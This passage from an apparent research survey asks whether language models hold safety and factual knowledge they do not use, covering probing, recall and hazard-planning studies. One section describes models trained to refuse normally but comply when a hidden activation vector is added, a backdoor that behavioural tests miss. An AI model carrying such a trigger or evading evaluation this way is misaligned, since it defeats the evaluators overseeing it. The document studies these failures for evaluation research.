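They also found that stopping the reasoning early made the refusal score fall less and made refusals more frequent. This agrees with the SafeChain result and suggests that it may occur because the heads that suppress refusal depend on what the model has written in its reasoning.

Finally, they trained models on the 700 examples, out of 40,000, with the largest falls. This reduced attack success to between 3 and 6%, and they take this as a sign that the models already had most of what they needed. But fast learning is weak evidence of this, because Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that a model could learn a fixed sentence, even an irrelevant one, within about 100 training steps.

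### The same behaviour with different internals

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models that behave safely but differ internally from ordinary safe models. They trained each of three small open models to keep refusing harmful requests, but to comply when someone adds a particular vector to its activations at one middle layer. The vector is only about 6% of the activations' usual size.

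Ordinary tests could not distinguish the altered models from the originals. On direct harmful requests, the altered models gave harmful answers 0 to 5% of the time and the originals 0 to 13%. Their rates of answering harmless requests differed by at most four percentage points. A probe trained on the original model separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both the original and altered models.

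Interventions did distinguish the altered models from the originals. With the vector added, the altered version of Gemma 2 2B complied with 96% of harmful requests, while the original complied with none. The researchers also searched for harmful changes to the activations without using any information about the vector from training. The search succeeded on 54 to 86% of requests to the altered models and 3 to 48% of requests to the originals. Random changes of the same size succeeded at most 12% of the time.

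Repeated sampling would probably have done no better than the other behavioural tests, because the training was designed to keep p unchanged. Two models can therefore have nearly the same p on every prompt an evaluator tries and still differ in what produces it.

The experiment measures how easily safe behaviour breaks down, which is separate from whether a model has safety knowledge. The altered models still refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so they could evidently tell the two apart. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues present them as proof that such models can exist, not that they are common. None of the four released safety-trained models they put through the same tests showed a large effect. The clearest effect was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a push in the harmful direction and with 8 after a random push.

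### When the facts are missing

Some models give unsafe answers because they lack the relevant facts. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,000 short factual questions about subjects such as Chinese law, discrimination, health and computer security. The questions are harmless, so a model has no reason to refuse them, and each has one correct answer. Of the 38 models tested, only three scored above 60 out of 100. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 73, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 17. All these models are now out of date. The scores also understate what the models knew about safety in general, because the researchers removed every question that four leading models all answered correctly.

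Two further tests suggest that many of the failures came from missing facts. Asking models to reflect on their answers and revise them raised accuracy by less than five percentage points, and OpenAI's reasoning models got worse. Giving the models search results also raised accuracy, most for the smaller models. A model that has a fact but fails to use it might recover it by thinking again, but a model that never learned the fact needs an outside source.

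Other failures may have been failures of recall. The same models did much better when the same questions were multiple choice, which Tan and colleagues compare to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Multiple choice also makes guessing easier. They argue that guessing does not explain the improvement, because the models were highly confident in their choices, but they also found that models were highly confident in their wrong answers, so confidence does little to rule out guessing.

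Recognising harm sometimes depends on knowing facts about safety, though the two are different abilities. A model that does not know a law cannot tell that a business plan breaks it. Tan and colleagues compared seven models and found that those with higher scores usually responded more safely to risky Chinese prompts, but this may only mean that better models do better at both. A reminder to think about safety would not help a model that lacks the necessary fact, so an evaluator who suspects missing knowledge should supply the fact and test again.

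### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

Models can also recognise a danger in a single action but fail to avoid it in a longer task. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that plan household tasks for an imaginary robot. Each model first classified 1,000 actions, half of them safe and half unsafe. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is unsafe only if the burner is hot. Each model then planned 243 tasks, such as microwaving a slice of potato when there is already a metal spoon in the microwave. A simulator carried out each plan and recorded any hazards. The average task took about 22 steps, in a scene with about 12 potential hazards.

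The last column in the table below gives a rough estimate of the share of plans that would be free of hazards if a model met 12 hazards in each plan and avoided each one as reliably as it flagged unsafe actions.

| Model | Flags unsafe actions | Flags safe actions | Hazard-free plans, basic prompt | Hazard-free plans, best prompt | Expected from flagging rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2% | 22.7% | 37.5% | 84.8% | 91% |
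| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 21.4% | 31.3% | 72.4% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% | 28.0% | 50.8% | 36% |

(The text of the paper gives 51.65% as Qwen3-32B's best result, but its results table lists that figure for a different model.)

Qwen3-32B flagged 91.8% of the unsafe actions, but only 28.0% of its plans were free of hazards. Much of this gap could come from a small error rate repeated over many hazards rather than from unused knowledge, just as all-of-N safe falls when N grows. This does not explain the result for Gemini-3-pro, which missed fewer than 1% of unsafe actions but still produced hazards in most of its plans under the basic prompt.

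The two tests also used different prompts. The classification prompt included a safety reminder, but the basic planning prompt had no safety guidelines. When Farag and colleagues added guidelines to the planning prompt, Gemini-3-pro's share of hazard-free plans rose from 37.5% to 70.4%. The guidelines summarised the kinds of hazard in the benchmark, so they added information as well as a reminder. But Gemini-3-pro already flagged nearly every unsafe action when classifying, so it probably learned little from them. Its failures under the basic prompt are among the clearest examples of unused safety knowledge in these studies.

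The same guidelines raised Qwen3-32B's share only from 28.0% to 32.5%, while worked examples of safe plans raised it to 47.3%. Qwen3-32B may have safety knowledge about the hazards but have difficulty tracking them through a long plan, which would be a limit on its planning rather than its knowledge.

The weaker models appear to lack safety knowledge. Even with the reminder, Qwen3-4B was poor at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, flagging 69.6% of the unsafe actions but also 40.4% of the safe ones. Yet with the basic prompt, 37.5% of its plans were free of hazards, the same share as for Gemini-3-pro. Qwen3-4B completed only 30.0% of the tasks, compared with 93.4% for Gemini-3-pro, and a plan that fails early has fewer opportunities to cause harm.

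### Combining the tests

No single test in this section can separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge, but several together can come close. An evaluator could sample answers to a set of harmful requests, ask the model directly whether each request is harmful, and then sample again with a safety cue that doesn't hint at what the harm is. The evaluator should also run matched harmless requests through every stage as controls. In the last stage, every prompt should include the cue, so that no outside classifier decides which prompts need it. The table's controls column describes how the model treats the harmless requests.

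| Sampled answers to harmful requests | Direct question about harmful requests | Benign controls | Harmful requests with a safety cue | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never safe | Calls them harmful | Calls them harmless and answers them, even with the cue | Mostly safe | Unused safety knowledge |
| Rarely or never safe | Calls them harmful | Calls them harmless, but refuses them with the cue | Mostly safe | The model recognises harm when asked, but the cue makes it refuse indiscriminately |
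| Rarely or never safe | Calls them harmful | Calls them harmless and answers them, even with the cue | Still unsafe | Knowledge that the cue does not bring into use, or a task the model cannot carry out safely |
| Rarely or never safe | Calls them harmful | Calls them harmful too, and refuses them with the cue | Mostly safe | No evidence of knowledge, because the model treats everything as suspect |
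| Rarely or never safe | Calls them harmless | Calls them harmless and answers them | Still unsafe | Missing knowledge, especially if supplying the relevant fact makes the answers safe |
| Sometimes safe | Cannot tell them from controls | Refuses them much less often than harmful requests | Safe more often | Knowledge that influences answers but that the model cannot report |
| Sometimes safe | Cannot tell them from controls | Refuses them as often as harmful requests | Safe more often, with more refusals of controls | Indiscriminate refusal |
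| Nearly always safe | Calls them harmful | Calls them harmless and answers them | Safe | Knowledge in use, though an intervention might still override it |

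## Factual knowledge that models hold but almost never produce

Factual questions test for unused knowledge more cleanly than harmful requests do. A question such as "Who wrote this novel?" has one right answer, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance and which there is no reason to withhold.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, partly because the answers are hard to guess. It leaves out capital cities, because there are only about 200, and professions, because a model can do fairly well by naming a common one.

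### Ranking answers instead of producing them

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by whether a model can rank right answers above wrong ones. They take a set of plausible answers to a question, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and score each answer using information from the model. Knowledge of that fact, K, is then

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

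K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to text, while internal methods may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external one.

One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The table shows three sets of scores from Gemma 2 9B.

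| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Score from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
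| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

In the first column of scores, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. In the second, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie does not count. The scores from the activations rank all eight pairs correctly, so K is 1, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Both right answers still score below one half, so a perfect K does not imply confidence.

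The full study asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions. For each question, it collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 more sampled at temperature 1, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The internal scorer was a probe trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. The external scorers were the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the model's probability of calling the answer correct when asked.

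The probe gave a higher average K than any external scorer for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.70 compared with 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the ranking was perfect, no correct answer appeared in any wording, and the reference answer had a calculated probability below 1%.

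Repeated sampling also produced right answers that the models may not have known. At least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44.3% of questions, but choosing the sample with the highest probe score gave the right answer for only 23.7%, little better than greedy decoding at 21.2%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the other right answers were guesses. If so, counting a fact as known whenever any of 1,000 samples is right treats some guesses as knowledge. This measure also misses facts that the model knows but doesn't produce in those samples.

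### How much of the knowledge is really hidden

The 40% gap may overstate how much knowledge is visible only in the activations. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the study tested only three, and unlike the probe, none was trained on labelled examples.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe of its activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. These probabilities were skewed so far towards "yes" that the answer never changed, which in signal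 detection terms is an extreme criterion. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in K. But the result shows that researchers should compare a probe with the best available reading of the output probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter model in the same logic test, the probe's advantage was less than one percentage point.

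A probe's scores may also depend on how an answer is written. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion, their probe still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 82% of the time. In the factual study, the reference answer came from a database and the wrong answers came from the model, so they could differ in style. It is less likely that the probe ranked the reference answer highly because it favours probable text. Training on greedy answers as right examples and high-temperature samples as wrong ones would tend to teach that preference, but it would count against an answer missing from 1,000 samples, which is improbable. Scoring the answers without the question would test more directly whether style affects the scores.

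Further training provides evidence of unused knowledge without relying on a probe. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded three models for correct answers to factual questions, then tested them on questions about different facts. Before training, some of the test questions had drawn no correct answer in 128 samples. After training, the models answered 6 to 13% of those questions correctly under greedy decoding. Since the training questions didn't cover those facts, the models had probably learned them earlier.

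The models could produce these facts, though rarely. A fact that appears in none of 128 samples could still have a probability of up to 2.3% per sample, and Yang and colleagues found that the untrained models could usually produce the recovered facts within 256 samples. Training made little difference on SimpleQA, a harder test on which the models initially answered about 4 to 5% of questions correctly.

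### Encoding and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but could not recall. The study used only models' answers, so it could test proprietary models, whose activations are not public. It took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and drew eight answers to each question from each of 13 models.

In the test for whether a model has encoded a fact, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. For example, a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money stops just before it names the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model then either continues the passage or answers a question placed at the end. It counts as having encoded the fact if more than half of its gradable answers are right on either task.

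To count as knowing the fact, the model must answer four questions without the passage, again getting more than half its answers right on each. Two questions ask who the bassist is, each in different words, and two give his name and ask for the band. A fact that the model encodes but does not know is a recall failure. This is a much weaker condition than never producing the answer, because a model that gets three of eight answers right on just one question also counts as not knowing the fact.

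The leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% when answering directly, and still failed to recall 11 to 12% when they could reason in writing first. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but their recall did not improve as much.

Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

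By writing out their reasoning, reasoning models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that the encoding test does detect stored knowledge. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons why reasoning helps even with simple facts. The extra tokens give the model more computation whatever they contain, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

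### What could inflate the encoding figures

A capable model may infer an answer it never stored from the many clues in a passage of about 100 words. The smallest Gemma model failed the encoding test on 85% of the facts, so the passages do not simply give the answers away, but a stronger model can make better guesses from the same clues. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would show how often it can guess correctly.

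The two tests also have different pass rules. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to show encoding, but all four questions to show knowledge. If it passed each task or question independently with probability 0.8, it would appear to encode 96% of facts and know 41%, even though the passage did not affect its accuracy. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller. The different pass rules don't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

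Some recall failures may be gaps in what the model learned. The encoding tasks test a fact only in the order Wikipedia states it, so a model could pass them without learning the reverse link from the bassist to the band. Calderon and colleagues reply that reversed questions were generally no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. This is good evidence that the models had learned such links, though a model can also answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong options.

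The 95 to 98% encoding rate may not apply to facts from less common sources, because developers train models heavily on Wikipedia. The researchers reviewed the facts on which all four leading models had failed at least one question and removed 43 as badly written, which could have raised the encoding rate by at most about two percentage points. The pass mark matters less, since encoding in the leading models stayed close to complete even when the researchers required more than 99% of answers to be right.

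### Supplying the first token

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a similar cue on 16 open models by starting each response with the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue. Their main results cover answers of at least two tokens, so the cue never supplied the whole answer.

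The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three English question sets. Other openings did not help. A random token lowered accuracy by an average of 22.7 percentage points. In two Llama models, a plausible wrong token lowered it by about 7 to 15 points. In the smaller of the two, a general opening such as "Given the question, my answer is" made almost no difference.

These controls show that the gain doesn't come merely from starting the response, but they don't rule out guessing. A wrong first token makes the right answer nearly impossible, while the right one narrows the possible answers. For example, someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris.

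Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. For example, the Olympic question might be tested with the start of "Paris" and with the start of "London". They used questions where the right token was not among the model's likely openings, and compared pairs in which the two tokens were about equally probable. If the cue only narrowed the choice, the model should continue from both tokens with equal confidence. The four models they tested were more confident when continuing from the right token in 60 to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%.

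The models therefore had some information about the right answer, but a preference this small can't show whether a model knows any particular fact. The preference was also too weak for the models to find the answer unaided. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters and chose by its own scores, accuracy improved only slightly, because it usually scored its original wrong start highest.

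They also compared the cue with sampled reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cue corrected 60% of the errors for which at least one of 16 reasoned attempts was right, and 27% of the others. They take this overlap as a sign that the model had encoded the answers. Guessing could also produce some of this overlap, because a question with few plausible answers is easier to get right with either a cue or 16 attempts.

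### What carries over to safety

The factual experiments show that a model can fail to produce an answer in many samples and still have information that identifies it. Sampling no safe answers therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks safety knowledge, as the effect of SafeThink's short safety cue also suggests. But the 9% and 26 to 34% rates are for particular facts and models, and don't measure how often a model gives a harmful answer despite having safety knowledge.

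One safe answer is also much weaker evidence of knowledge than one correct fact, because a model can easily refuse by chance. The first-token test has the same weakness. After the start of an author's name, the model must still supply the rest, but after "I'm sorry" it has almost finished refusing, whether or not the request is harmful.

Many safety questions, such as how much of a song a model may quote, also lack an agreed answer, and K has no clear meaning unless evaluators agree which answers are right.

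Training creates another difference, because developers directly reward models for refusing some requests and helping with others. A harmful answer is not a recall failure if the model has already identified the hazard but its trained tendency to help outweighs it, as with the *SEAM* agent that confirmed the booking.

An equivalent safety experiment should therefore test whether the model knows about a specific hazard, and separately measure whether it acts on that knowledge. The bleach-and-acid task from *SayDo* would be suitable because its hazard, chlorine gas, has a name. The harmless version could have water in the beaker.

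| Factual test | Safety version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1,000 answers and look for the right name | Sample 1,000 responses and count those that name chlorine and those that avoid the mixture | Count the same responses when the beaker holds water |
| Rank right answers above plausible wrong ones | Rank "chlorine gas" above other plausible hazards, using output probabilities and a probe trained on other hazards | Rank the same hazards with the task removed, and with water in the beaker |
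| Complete the source text | Complete a chemistry passage that stops before it names the gas | Use passages about invented chemicals to measure guessing |
| Supply the first token of the answer | Begin the response with "The main danger is" and the first token of "chlorine" | Use the first token of another hazard, and the opening words alone |

The evaluator would need many such hazards, and people would have to agree in advance which versions are dangerous. If a model ranked chlorine first only when the beaker held acid, but never named the gas or avoided the mixture in 1,000 responses, that would be the safety equivalent of the facts that models ranked perfectly and never produced. If the model named chlorine and poured the bleach anyway, the failure would be in how it weighed the hazard against the instruction.

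The design works only when the harm depends on a fact. A request for hate speech contains no hidden hazard for the model to name. An evaluator would instead have to test whether the model's judgments follow a norm that people agree on, using matched requests that fall on either side of that norm.
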